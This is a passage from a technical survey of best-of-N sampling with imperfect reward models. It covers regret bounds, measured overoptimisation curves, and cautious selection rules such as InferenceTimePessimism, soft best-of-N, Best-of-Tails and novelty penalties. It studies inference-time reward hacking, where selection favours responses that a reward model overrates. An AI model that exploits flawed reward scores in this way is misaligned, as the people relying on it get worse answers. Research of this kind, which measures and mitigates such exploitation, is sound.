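Some regret remains no matter how many samples the developer draws or which selection rule they use. A response with probability p under the reference model can have an error of ε_RM/√p without pushing the mean squared error above ε_RM². If that response is the best one, C* is 1/p and this error equals √(C*·ε_RM²). The mean squared error can therefore be small even when the best response's score is badly wrong.

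Huang and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Take any selection rule and any value of C* from 16 up to the largest that the reference model permits. There is then a true reward, a reward model with mean squared error at most ε_RM², and a comparison policy with coverage coefficient at most C*, for which

regret ≥ ¼·√(C*·ε_RM²)

In the proof, the reward model gives every response the same score, so the scores can't show which responses are better. If the selection rule departs far from the reference model's probabilities, the proof uses true rewards that make the responses the rule favours bad, and sampling from the reference model would have been better. If the rule stays close to those probabilities, the proof uses true rewards that make some rare responses good, and a policy that favours them does better, so no rule does well in both cases.

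This is a worst case over true rewards and reward models. A particular reward model with the same ε_RM may have errors only where they don't increase the regret.

### Regret specific to best-of-N

The general upper bound on best-of-N's regret shrinks like ε_RM^(2/3), more slowly than this lower bound, which shrinks like ε_RM. Huang and colleagues show that the slower rate comes from best-of-N itself, not from a loose proof.

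They first show that the term √(N·ε_RM²), which grows with N, is unavoidable. For a given N, they construct a prompt with an ordinary response, a best response and a trap. The trap has probability 1/(2N), the highest score, and a true reward that is min(√(N·ε_RM²), 1) below the best. Because the trap is so rare, its error adds at most ε_RM²/2 to the mean squared error. But N draws include it with probability at least 0.39, and best-of-N returns it whenever they do. The regret is therefore at least 0.39·min(√(N·ε_RM²), 1).

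The construction rules out a better guarantee from ε_RM alone. It uses a different trap for each N, so it doesn't imply that the regret on a fixed prompt keeps rising like √N. In the running example, the regret levels off at 0.8.

No choice of N improves on the ε_RM^(2/3) rate. The proof uses a prompt with an infinite sequence of possible responses. Under the reference model, each response is a quarter as likely as the one before. Under the comparison policy, each is half as likely, up to a cutoff far along the sequence. The comparison policy therefore puts substantial probability on responses that the reference model seldom produces. With fewer than about ε_RM^(−2/3) samples, any selection rule misses too many of these responses and loses about ε_RM^(2/3). With more samples, best-of-N can lose √(N·ε_RM²), which is at least as much. The rewards in the construction may again depend on N.

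A selection rule that trusts high scores less, Huang and colleagues' InferenceTimePessimism, reaches the general lower bound up to a constant factor.

### Why right-or-wrong tasks are favourable

Suppose each response has a true reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and the reference model is correct with probability p. A natural comparison policy samples from the reference model until it gets a correct response. Every correct response is then 1/p times as likely under the comparison policy as under the reference model, so C* = C_∞ = 1/p and the faster rate applies.

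With graded rewards, the best response may be one particular text that the reference model almost never writes. In a right-or-wrong task, all correct responses are equally good, so sampling a best response only requires the reference model to be correct reasonably often. If each sample is correct with probability p, the chance that N samples are all wrong is (1 − p)^N, so (1/p)·log(1/δ) samples keep it below δ. For p = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 92 samples. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) proves a more general regret bound for binary rewards when the selector can evaluate the true reward. In that bound, N also grows with log(1/δ).

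Sriraman and Block reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They prove that best-of-N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, and expected reward is a special case of win rate when rewards are binary.

Huang and colleagues suspect that this is why best-of-N often did about as well as their more cautious rule in their main experiments, which all used tasks with right or wrong answers. They expect a bigger difference with finer grading, such as checking the whole proof as well as the final answer. But even with binary rewards, the reward model can make errors, and best-of-N can overoptimise if N is too large.

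### Measured curves

Researchers had measured the rise and fall of true reward well before this theory. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost of human labels by using the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, which they called the gold reward. They labeled pairs of responses with this model, trained smaller reward models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) on 90,000 of these comparisons, and then used the smaller models to select responses.

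They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference model. For best-of-N they computed the divergence as

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which is exact if repeated responses are negligible and an upper bound otherwise. The average gain in gold reward over a single sample followed

gain = d·(α − β·d)

where α and β are constants fitted for each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to N = 1,000, then tested it with N up to 60,000. Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model.

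Because d grows slowly with N, the formula implies a broad peak. If the best N is 1,000, N = 100 loses about 5% of the peak gain and N = 10,000 loses about 3%. Even N = 16 achieves about 80% of the peak gain. Choosing the wrong N matters more when the best N is small. If the best N is 4, choosing 16 loses almost half of the gain.

This decline is much slower than the √N growth in the worst-case bound. This is probably because the worst case always includes a trap whose rarity matches the chosen N, while ordinary reward models needn't have traps at every level of rarity.

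Gao and colleagues also found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that more data generally gave higher gold rewards. But they found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for that law using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each model, they measured the gold reward of best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the peak.

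The peak gain grew roughly as √(log m), where m is the number of comparisons. For the smallest reward model, √(log m) explained 99.2% of the variation between training sets, compared with 80.3% for √m and 57.1% for m. Plain log m explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root. Log m fitted the smallest model slightly better when about a third of the labels were flipped, but √(log m) had a statistically significant advantage for the larger models without this noise. Either way, the returns to data diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log m) by only 40%.

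Their theory treats responses as independent draws with normally distributed rewards. If selection may move a KL divergence of K away from the reference model, the gain is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pm)})

where σ is the spread of the true rewards and p is the fraction of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Either K or the data can be the bottleneck. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend that K grow like log(pm). For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so N can grow as a power of the number of comparisons. Their upper and lower bounds leave the power somewhere between one half and one.

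This rule describes trends but can't give a developer a specific K, because p is a stylised quantity that nobody measures. The theory also doesn't explain why true reward falls after the peak. It assumes a reward model that scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons. With such scores a larger K never hurts, but trained reward models aren't guaranteed to produce them.

Huang and colleagues' experiments show how much the outcome depends on the reward model. They ran best-of-N with N = 8,192 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and compared its accuracy with that of a single sample:

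| Reward model | Change in accuracy, Phi-3-Mini | Change in accuracy, Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | −12.1% |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +22.5% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +58.3% |
| ARMO-RM (8 billion) | +13.1% | +63.7% |

The percentages are relative to the accuracy of the language model on its own. With the weakest reward model, choosing from thousands of samples gave worse answers than taking a single sample. For some combinations of task, language model and reward model, accuracy kept rising with N. Whether it eventually falls depends on the errors among the highest-scoring responses.

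### Choosing N when coverage and error are unknown

The formula for the best N requires C* and ε_RM, and a developer rarely knows either. Labelling random samples with their true reward gives an estimate of ε_RM², but rare large errors can dominate the average. In the running example, ten random samples will not include D 60% of the time, and without D the estimate would be about 0.009 instead of 0.033. C* is harder to estimate because it depends on how often the reference model produces responses that nobody may have seen yet. It is easier to estimate for right-or-wrong tasks, where it is one divided by the success rate.

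It is usually better to skip these quantities and measure the curve directly. For a few hundred prompts, say, the developer samples a pool of responses, scores them with the reward model, and finds their true rewards with an answer key, tests or human judges. There is no need to draw a new batch for each N. Rank the m responses in a prompt's pool from the lowest score to the highest. In a random subset of N, the response with rank i wins with probability

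(i − 1 choose N − 1) / (m choose N)

because all the other members must come from the i − 1 responses below it. Averaging the true rewards with these weights gives an unbiased estimate of best-of-N's true reward, for every N up to m. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues both used this estimator, which comes from Nakano and colleagues' 2021 paper on WebGPT. The estimate gets noisy as N approaches m, since only the few highest-scoring responses then count, so the pool should be several times larger than the largest N under consideration.

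The developer can then choose the N with the highest average true reward. Since the highest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck, it makes sense to check that N on separate prompts. A single N is a compromise because the best N differs between prompts, and Huang and colleagues point out that a developer may have no way to find it for each prompt.

Labelled pools can also be used to decide whether to sample more than once. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) uses the split of regret into the loss from sampling and the loss from choosing. Suppose that, after subtracting a constant shared by all responses to the prompt, every reward error is at most ε. The loss from choosing is then at most 2ε, so best-of-N is certain to beat a single sample if it reduces the loss from sampling by more than 2ε. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the running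 example, four samples reduce the loss from sampling by 0.19, far less than the required 0.95, but best-of-4 still lowers the regret by 0.10.

Comparing best-of-N with a simple baseline is worthwhile even for published reward models. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) evaluates 14 scoring methods, including one that uses only response length, on five benchmarks with checkable answers and 32 sampled answers per question. The baseline always returns the answer in the same position, such as the 17th, chosen in hindsight. This is little better than picking at random, but it beat best-of-32 in 30 of the 70 combinations of method and benchmark. The benchmarks keep only questions with at least one correct answer among the samples, so whenever best-of-32 chose a wrong answer, a correct one was available. The paper also derives limits on the regret from summary statistics of how well the scores agreed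 with the truth, but almost all of these limits were 1, the largest possible regret.

If no true rewards are available, a modest N such as 4 to 16 is probably the sensible choice. It gets much of the gain if the true reward peaks at a large N and limits the loss if it peaks at a small one.

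## Selecting less greedily when the reward model may be wrong

In best-of-N, the sample size N sets both how thorough the search is and how heavily the selection relies on high scores. A developer who lowers N to avoid D in the running example will therefore miss A and B more often. Several newer rules separate these two effects. They either choose among the samples at random, with better odds for higher scores, or lower the scores of suspicious responses before choosing. In the three-term split, this reduces the error on the chosen response but increases either the score gap or the underestimate of the best response.

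This is only worthwhile if the highest scores are unreliable, and the published gains over best-of-N with a well-chosen N are often small.

### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues start from the bound in the previous section, by which a policy π with coverage coefficient C_π has an average reward error of at most √(C_π·ε_RM²). Their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, therefore penalises a large C_π and aims for the policy that maximises

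E_π[r̂] − (β/2)·(C_π − 1)

The quantity (C_π − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence from the reference model, and β sets how strongly the rule penalises it. The solution multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a weight

w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where the threshold λ makes the new probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below λ get no weight, and above λ the weight rises in a straight line.

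The algorithm approximates this policy from samples:

1. Draw N responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which the average weight of these samples is 1.
3. Go through another N draws and accept each response y with probability w(y)/M, where M = (R_max − λ)/β is the largest weight any response could have. Return the first one accepted.
4. If nothing is accepted, return one more draw from the reference model.

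Finding λ requires little computation beyond sorting the responses by score. Suppose β is 0.1 and the sampled proportions match the true probabilities in the running example. If every response had a positive weight, λ would be the average score minus β, which is 0.6095 − 0.1 = 0.5095. This is above C's score of 0.50, so C must get zero weight. Without C, the remaining responses have a total probability of 0.45 and contribute 0.3345 to the average score, so λ = (0.3345 − 0.1)/0.45 = 0.521. All three remaining scores are above 0.521, so the calculation stops. The weights are 2.29 for A, 1.99 for B and 3.79 for D. Since M is 4.8, the rule accepts a response after about five draws on average.

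With unlimited samples, different values of β give these results:

| β | Chance of returning D | Average score gap | Average error on the chosen response | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.065 | 0.124 | 0.088 | 0.462 |
| 0.2 | 0.123 | 0.060 | 0.100 | 0.410 |
| 0.1 | 0.189 | −0.008 | 0.118 | 0.360 |
| 0.05 | 0.268 | −0.022 | 0.170 | 0.399 |
| 0.02 | 0.503 | −0.064 | 0.327 | 0.513 |
| 0.005 | 1 | −0.150 | 0.700 | 0.800 |

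A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, whose regret is 0.475, and with a tiny β it returns D every time. The rule's lowest regret is 0.357, at β ≈ 0.11, which is only slightly better than the 0.373 of best-of-4. But with unlimited samples, best-of-N has a regret of 0.80, while this rule stays at 0.360 if β is 0.1.

### Why three terms are enough

The split of the regret gives the guarantee in a few lines. Let π_β be the policy that solves the penalised problem exactly, with coverage coefficient C_β. The comparison policy's average underestimate is at most √(C*·ε_RM²), as before. No policy does better than π_β on the penalised objective, so the score gap satisfies

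E_π*[r̂] − E_π_β[r̂] ≤ (β/2)·(C* − C_β)

The error on the chosen response is at most √(C_β·ε_RM²). A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so this is at most (β/2)·C_β + ε_RM²/(2β). When we add everything up, the terms with C_β cancel:

regret ≤ √(C*·ε_RM²) + (β/2)·C* + ε_RM²/(2β)

The middle term is the estimated reward that cautious selection may lose, and it grows with β. The last term comes from overestimated responses and shrinks as β grows. Huang and colleagues prove the same bound, up to constant factors, for the algorithm with a finite N.

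The bound is smallest at β = ε_RM/√C*, where it equals 2√(C*·ε_RM²). This minimum is eight times the lower bound that applies to every selection rule. No choice of N gives best-of-N a guarantee like this under average coverage.

The formula for β is only a rough guide, even for a developer who knows C* and ε_RM. In the running example, it gives β ≈ 0.041 and a regret of 0.416, which is higher than best-of-4's.

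### More samples, and what they cost

The bound doesn't depend on N once N reaches a minimum value, so for a fixed β, the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonic. If the rule's true reward is above the guaranteed level at some N, it can still fall as N grows, but not below that level. In their experiments, accuracy was close to monotonic.

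The minimum N is a constant times

(R_max/β)·log(R_max/(β·ε_RM²))

With the best β, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to √C*/ε_RM, apart from the logarithm. Best-of-N reaches its own, weaker guarantee with about ε_RM^(−2/3) samples. Huang and colleagues show that the extra samples are unavoidable by constructing problems on which any rule with N samples has a regret of at least about 1/N, so getting the regret down to ε_RM takes about 1/ε_RM samples.

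In the previous section's example, with C* = C_∞ = 20 and ε_RM = 0.001, the exact policy would have a regret of at most 0.009, but the formula gives about 100,000 samples, not counting the theorem's unspecified constant. Best-of-N guarantees a regret of at most 0.022 with about 150 samples. If even the largest probability ratio is moderate, best-of-N offers a much better trade-off between regret and number of samples.

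Rejection sampling would need far more draws with a more familiar penalty, the KL divergence. The solution under that penalty has weights proportional to e^(r̂/β), and the number of draws needed is roughly the largest weight. For β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, that can approach e^10, or about 22,000, compared with about 10 for the chi-squared penalty. Huang and colleagues note that a KL penalty can fail to achieve the optimal regret whatever its strength.

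### Results on mathematics and chemistry questions

Huang and colleagues compared the two rules with N = 8,192 on GSM8K, the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (a multiple-choice benchmark), and MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems. They sampled about 20,000 responses per prompt and drew random subsets from this pool. Unlike in the theory, the implementation uses the same samples to compute λ and to accept a response, and it uses best-of-N if it accepts nothing.

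The percentages are changes in the accuracy of Phi-3-Mini relative to a single sample:

| Task | Rule | OASST | GEMMA-RM | LLAMA-RM | ARMO-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Best-of-N | −5.61 | +4.10 | +12.12 | +13.12 |
| GSM8K | InferenceTimePessimism | +0.87 | +5.61 | +12.03 | +12.44 |
| MMLU | Best-of-N | −5.61 | +7.57 | +25.41 | +16.20 |
| MMLU | InferenceTimePessimism | −0.71 | +14.29 | +24.48 | +21.12 |
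| MATH | Best-of-N | +3.32 | +15.36 | +41.74 | +21.72 |
| MATH | InferenceTimePessimism | +3.41 | +18.36 | +41.47 | +26.72 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with OASST, the weakest reward model, where selecting cautiously turns a loss of 5.61% into a gain of 0.87%. The margins of error are about 1 on GSM8K, around 4 on MATH, and 5 or 6 on MMLU, so most of the other differences could be noise. With LLAMA-RM, best-of-N does better on all three tasks, but by less than one percentage point each time.

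The comparison also gives the cautious rule an advantage, because the table uses the best β for each combination but the same large N for best-of-N throughout. Tuning N would have avoided some of the losses. Yu, who worked on a later method (described below) with one of Huang's co-authors, observes that InferenceTimePessimism struggles to beat best-of-N when N is optimal. It is probably most useful as protection against choosing too large an N.

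### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N changes only the last step of best-of-N. It draws N responses, scores them, and then picks response i at random with probability

e^(r̂(y_i)/τ) / Σ_j e^(r̂(y_j)/τ)

where τ is a temperature. As τ approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-N. A very large τ makes all the samples equally likely, which amounts to drawing a single response. In between, the rule sometimes passes over the top score, which enlarges the score gap but reduces the error on the chosen response when the top score is a mistake.

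As N grows, the rule approaches the policy that maximises E_π[r̂] minus τ times the KL divergence from the reference model. KL penalises rare responses much less than chi-squared does. For a policy that always returns one response, which has probability p under the reference model, the KL divergence is log(1/p) and the chi-squared divergence is (1/p − 1)/2. If p is one in a million, these are about 14 and 500,000. The smaller KL penalty makes it easier for the policy to favour a rare response, whether that response is excellent or the reward model has overrated it.

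A small mean squared error therefore isn't enough to control the error on the chosen response under a KL penalty. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* instead uses the error measures mentioned in the previous section, which give extra weight to large errors:

ε_b² = (1/b)·log E_π_ref[e^(b·(r̂ − r*)²)]

Here b is the inverse temperature, 1/τ. In the running example, this measure is 0.040 for b = 1, 0.205 for b = 10 and 0.460 for b = 100.

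A standard result, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, shows why this measure suits the rule. For any policy π,

E_π[(r̂ − r*)²] ≤ ε_b² + KL(π‖π_ref)/b

It plays the same role for KL that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality plays for coverage. With unlimited samples, the score gap is at most τ·KL(π*‖π_ref), so the regret satisfies

regret ≤ √(C*·ε_RM²) + τ·KL(π*‖π_ref) + √(ε_b² + τ·KL(π_τ‖π_ref))

where π_τ is the policy that soft best-of-N approaches. Lowering τ shrinks the allowance for the score gap but raises ε_b² towards the largest squared error. With a perfect reward model, smoothing can only lose true reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* accordingly finds that smoothing helps most when the reward model is poor.

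Selecting less greedily only partly fixes the problem. In the running example with unlimited samples, the best temperature, about 0.2, gives a regret of 0.438. This is far below best-of-N's 0.80 but above the 0.373 of best-of-4. Any exponential weighting steep enough to avoid C still puts too much weight on D.

### Best-of-Poisson and HedgeTune

Soft best-of-N has two settings, N and τ. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes Best-of-Poisson, which has only one, μ. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one so that there is always a response to return, and runs best-of-N with that many samples.

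To analyse the rule, they replace each score with its percentile q among the reference model's responses, from 0 to 1. The density of the chosen response's percentile is then

(μq + 1)·e^(μ(q − 1))

which is close to the exponential weighting that a KL penalty produces. When the two policies have the same average percentile, their KL divergences from the reference model differ by at most 0.007. Best-of-Poisson therefore gives nearly the best possible percentile for a given KL divergence, using μ + 1 samples on average.

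This does not make it safer than best-of-N in terms of regret. Its expected true reward is an average of the expected true rewards of best-of-N at different sample sizes, so it can never exceed best-of-N's at the optimal N. In the running example, its lowest regret is 0.386, at μ ≈ 4.

HedgeTune, from the same paper, is a way to choose the settings of these rules. It needs a labelled pool of responses like the one for measuring best-of-N's curve, with true rewards perhaps from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use every time. HedgeTune converts the scores to percentiles and solves for the setting at which a little more selection pressure stops helping. For best-of-N, the condition is

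∫ r*(q)·(1 + N·ln q)·q^(N − 1) dq = 0

where r*(q) is the true reward at percentile q and the integral runs from 0 to 1. For soft best-of-N, the condition is that the true reward and the percentile have zero covariance among the responses that the rule selects. In other words, the developer should stop sharpening the selection when a higher score no longer predicts a better response among those likely to win.

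Khalaf and colleagues justify solving for a single point with a theorem that, as selection gets stronger, the true reward either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it fails for some. Suppose the true reward is 1 between the 80th and 90th percentiles and in the top 0.1%, and 0 everywhere else. The average true reward of best-of-N rises to 0.28 at N = 7, falls to about 0.05 at N = 45, and then climbs towards 1. For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold if r*(q) has at most one turning point. Since the solution could be a minimum, plotting the whole curve as well as solving the equation is wise.

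One synthetic test used 60,000 generated responses to a single summarisation prompt and a reward model that was wrong only for the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. Even when this affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N when N was about 50 or more. Best-of-N with a smaller N would also have avoided much of the loss.

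They then trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model, in some cases with 25% label noise. They tested these on 800 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with 12,600 responses per prompt. When the true reward under best-of-N peaked and then fell as N grew, soft best-of-N with a tuned temperature reached about the same peak and stayed there. When the trained model's scores always conflicted with the larger model's, the best temperature was the one that ignored the scores completely.

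### Best-of-Tails

A single level of caution may not suit every prompt. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts it according to how the reward model's scores are distributed near their maximum.

Hsu and colleagues describe this upper end with an index κ. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the share of responses within a distance u of the maximum is roughly u^(1/κ). With κ = 0.5, about 1% of responses score above 0.9, while with κ = 2 about 32% do. They call a large κ a "heavy tail", meaning that many responses score close to the maximum, although the phrase usually suggests a few extreme values far from the rest.

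Best-of-Tails works as follows:

1. Draw N responses, score them and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Estimate κ from the top K scores, where K is about √N. The estimate is the average of log[(1 − r_(K+1))/(1 − r_(i))] over those scores, where r_(i) is the i-th highest.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is typically the median estimate over many prompts.
4. Choose a sample at random with weights proportional to (1 + (α − 1)·r̂/τ)^(1/(α − 1)).

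As α approaches 1, these weights become the exponential weights of soft best-of-N. At α = 2, they are linear in the score. The rule therefore selects most aggressively when high scores are rare and more cautiously when they are common.

The argument for this uses a regret bound with five parts:

regret ≤ 2·R_max·TV − gain + √(C* − 1)·(ε_RM + ‖r̂‖) + √C_w·ε_RM

TV is the distance between the ideal weighted policy and its approximation from N samples. The gain is how much the weighting raises the average estimated reward. C* and ε_RM measure coverage and reward error, as before, and ‖r̂‖ is the root mean square of the scores under the reference model. C_w is the coverage coefficient of the weighted policy. Only the sampling error, the gain and the last term depend on the weights, so Hsu and colleagues compare weighting rules by these three terms. Linear weights keep C_w smaller when many scores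 are near the maximum, while exponential weights achieve a larger gain when high scores are rare.

The bound gives little information about the actual size of the regret. Even with a perfect reward model and unlimited samples, the term √(C* − 1)·‖r̂‖ remains, and in the running example it is about 2.7, although regret cannot exceed 1. A rule with a smaller upper bound also doesn't necessarily have lower regret. More importantly, κ depends only on the scores, not on whether they are right, so two reward models with the same distribution of scores get the same α even if one is wrong about all its top responses.

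Hsu and colleagues tested the rule on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm with four reward models and N up to 1,024. The results varied by combination:

- With Mistral-7B and Gemma-RM on MATH, Best-of-Tails beat all the other rules.
- With Llama-3-3B and Llama-RM on MMLU, it matched best-of-N.
- With Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-RM on GSM8K, it behaved like their version of InferenceTimePessimism.

That version stopped improving early, which they take as a sign of excessive caution. But the weights they give for it are proportional to r̂ or to 1 + r̂/τ, without the threshold λ. In the running example, such weights can't reduce the regret below 0.454, compared with 0.357 when λ is included. If the experiments used the weights as written, their results understate how well Huang and colleagues' rule can perform.

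The estimate of κ is also noisy with fewer than about 50 samples, and scores that form several clusters can mislead it.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar responses

A penalty on the whole policy can separate A from D only by their scores, because both have probability 0.05. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, instead try to estimate which individual scores are unreliable. Their method, called caution, reverses a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for visiting unfamiliar situations.

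The developer first samples ordinary responses from the language model and trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on them. This requires prompts but no quality labels. The network should predict well on responses like those it has seen and badly on unusual ones, so its squared prediction error, u(y), serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. At selection time, the rule returns the response with the highest value of

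r̂(y) − ρ·u(y)

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. Putting this penalised score into the three-term identity shows what it changes. The error on the chosen response falls by ρ·u(ŷ), and the underestimate of the best response grows by ρ·u(y*). If the penalty is large enough to cancel every overestimate and the best response is among the samples, then

regret ≤ r*(y*) − r̂(y*) + ρ·u(y*)

The rule works well if the best response looks familiar. Suppose the penalty is 0.2 for D and zero for the others. D then scores 0.70, below A and B, and the regret at N = 16 drops from 0.50 to 0.13. If A gets the same penalty because it is equally rare, B has the highest penalised score and the regret is about 0.30, which is still an improvement, but best-of-N can no longer benefit from finding A.

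Yu and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which responses are normally distributed vectors. The true reward depends on a few directions, and the reward model weights those correctly but also depends on irrelevant directions. Let s be the standard deviation of the true reward and t that of the irrelevant part of the reward model's score, and suppose the true reward and the irrelevant part are independent. The highest true reward among N samples averages s·M_N, where M_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, roughly √(2·log N). Best-of-N selection with the reward model achieves an average true reward of s·M_N/√(1 + t²/s²). When t = s, this is 29% below s·M_N at every N.

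The regret of best-of-N relative to the best sample therefore grows like √(log N). With a penalty that accurately measures the irrelevant part, the regret stays below a constant. If t = s = 1 and there is one irrelevant direction, this constant is about 0.80, so the penalty is guaranteed to lower regret only from about N = 200. The model also doesn't reproduce the most worrying behaviour, a fall in true reward as N grows. In the model, best-of-N's true reward keeps rising, only more slowly than it could. Yu and colleagues present the model as an aid to intuition and don't claim that it is realistic.

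The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the language model and OASST as the reward model, with the predictor trained only on GSM8K responses. The table gives accuracy in percent, first at the best N and then at N = 512:

| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, 71.5 | 81.3, 80.3 | 82.6, 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, 8.5 | 13.6, 11.9 | 12.3, 10.1 |
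| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, 1.7 | 22.9, 22.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination beats best-of-N even at the best N for best-of-N, which is stronger evidence than a win at N = 512. On the other two benchmarks, the penalty alone, which chooses the most familiar-looking response, does better than the combination. The reward model is so unreliable there that using its scores at all makes the selection worse.

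Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In the paper's example, the penalty lowered the score of a response that was wrong and also lacked the required answer format. A preference for familiar responses will favour answers in the expected format, but it's unclear how much that preference would help with open-ended writing.

A mixing weight set the strength of the penalty, from 0 (reward model alone) to 1 (penalty alone). In a separate sweep on GSM8K, weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0% accuracy at N = 512, compared with 71.2% for the reward model alone. Predicting the features of a randomly initialised network, as the original technique does, reached at most 74.9%. Larger predictors had about half the prediction error of small ones but gave slightly lower accuracy, probably because they also predicted well on unusual responses.

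### Choosing a rule

Every rule has at least one setting that depends on how wrong the reward model is, so each still requires some true rewards.

| Rule | Settings to tune | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | N | None |
| InferenceTimePessimism | β | A known maximum score |
| Soft best-of-N | N and τ | None |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ | A variable number of samples |
| Best-of-Tails | τ, κ₀ and K | Scores between 0 and 1, at least 50 samples |
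| Caution | Strength of the penalty, and N | The reward model's internal features and a trained predictor |

Best-of-N and Best-of-Poisson use only the order of the scores. The other rules also use the sizes of the scores, so a developer who replaces or rescales the reward model has to retune them. For example, doubling every score has the same effect on InferenceTimePessimism as halving β.

It makes sense to look first at how measured true reward changes with N under best-of-N. If it is still rising at the largest N the compute budget allows, a more cautious selection rule will help little. If it peaks earlier, the simplest remedy is to use the N at the peak, which often gives most of the benefit of a more cautious rule.

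InferenceTimePessimism is more attractive than soft best-of-N when the same N must work for many kinds of prompt, or when the budget may grow later without anyone retuning the system. The developer can set N as high as the budget allows and tune only β. Soft best-of-N is easier to add to an existing system and always returns one of the N samples, but its KL-like weighting protects less against rare, badly overrated responses.

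Caution suits a reward model that makes its worst errors on unusual responses, if the developer can access the model's internal features. It is a poor fit for tasks where the best answers are themselves unusual. Best-of-Tails is worth trying when prompts have very different score distributions, although its extra settings make it easier to get a good result by chance during tuning. A fair test of any of these rules compares it with best-of-N at its own best N, on prompts that were not used to tune either method.

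## Submitting several responses and isolating the error on the best one

When a task allows several attempts, a selection rule can submit k of its N samples, and only the best of the k counts. Di and colleagues prove a regret bound for this setting with one term for the error on the best response, ε_opt, and another for the errors on the submitted responses. Only the second term shrinks as k grows.

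### Choosing k of N

If a rule submits ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k, its regret is

regret = r*(y*) − E[max_i r*(ŷ_i)]

When every answer is either right or wrong, minimising this regret means maximising the probability that at least one submission is correct. Researchers call that probability pass@k, but the usual pass@k involves no selection. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard estimate: if M of K sampled responses are correct, a random subset of size k contains a correct one with probability

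1 − (K − M choose k) / (K choose k)

If 5 of 500 responses are correct, ten chosen at random will include a correct one 9.6% of the time. A good selection rule could succeed far more often with the same 500 responses.

In the running example, a second submission eliminates the loss from choosing wrongly. D is the only response that outscores a better one, so the best sampled response always has one of the two highest scores. If best-of-N submits its two top-scoring distinct responses, only the loss from sampling remains, and the regret is 0.283 at N = 4, 0.132 at N = 16 and 0.011 at N = 64. With one submission, the regret rises from 0.373 to 0.504 and then 0.770, because D has the highest score in most large batches.

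### The assumptions, and where free text breaks them

Di and colleagues assume that the mean squared reward error is at most ε_RM² and that there is a single best response y*, with a true reward of 1, so C* is one divided by the probability of y*.

Their selection rule also needs responses to recur, because it counts how often each one appears. This is reasonable for a mathematics problem if "response" means the final answer, because hundreds of different solutions may end in the same number.

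Filtering responses by how often they appear in the sample fails for free text. If a model writes 500 essays, they will almost certainly all be different, so each makes up 0.2% of the sample. A threshold above 0.2% then discards all of them, and any other threshold keeps all of them. The coverage coefficient is also useless here, because the probability of any one exact essay is extremely small.

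The uniqueness assumption matters less. If several responses are equally good, the proof below works for the one that is most likely under the reference model. But this doesn't help with free text, where even the most likely excellent essay is extremely improbable. Di and colleagues leave open how to define coverage when there are several best responses.

A developer could try to group texts that mean the same thing and count the groups. For programs, the developer might group those that give the same outputs on a set of test inputs. For essays, someone has to decide which differences matter, and the counts would be invalid if the grouping put good and bad essays together.

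### Best-of-Majority

The rule that Di and colleagues propose, Best-of-Majority, works as follows:

1. Draw N responses and count how often each distinct response appears.
2. Discard every response whose share of the samples is below a threshold α.
3. Score the remaining responses with the reward model.
4. Submit the k with the highest scores, or all of them if no more than k remain.

With α = 0, this is best-of-N with k submissions. The filter removes responses that the reference model rarely produces because they are probably also rare in the reward model's training data, so their scores are less reliable. InferenceTimePessimism addresses the same problem, but Best-of-Majority uses simple counts and doesn't require the responses' probabilities. Filtering before scoring can also reduce the number of calls to the reward model.

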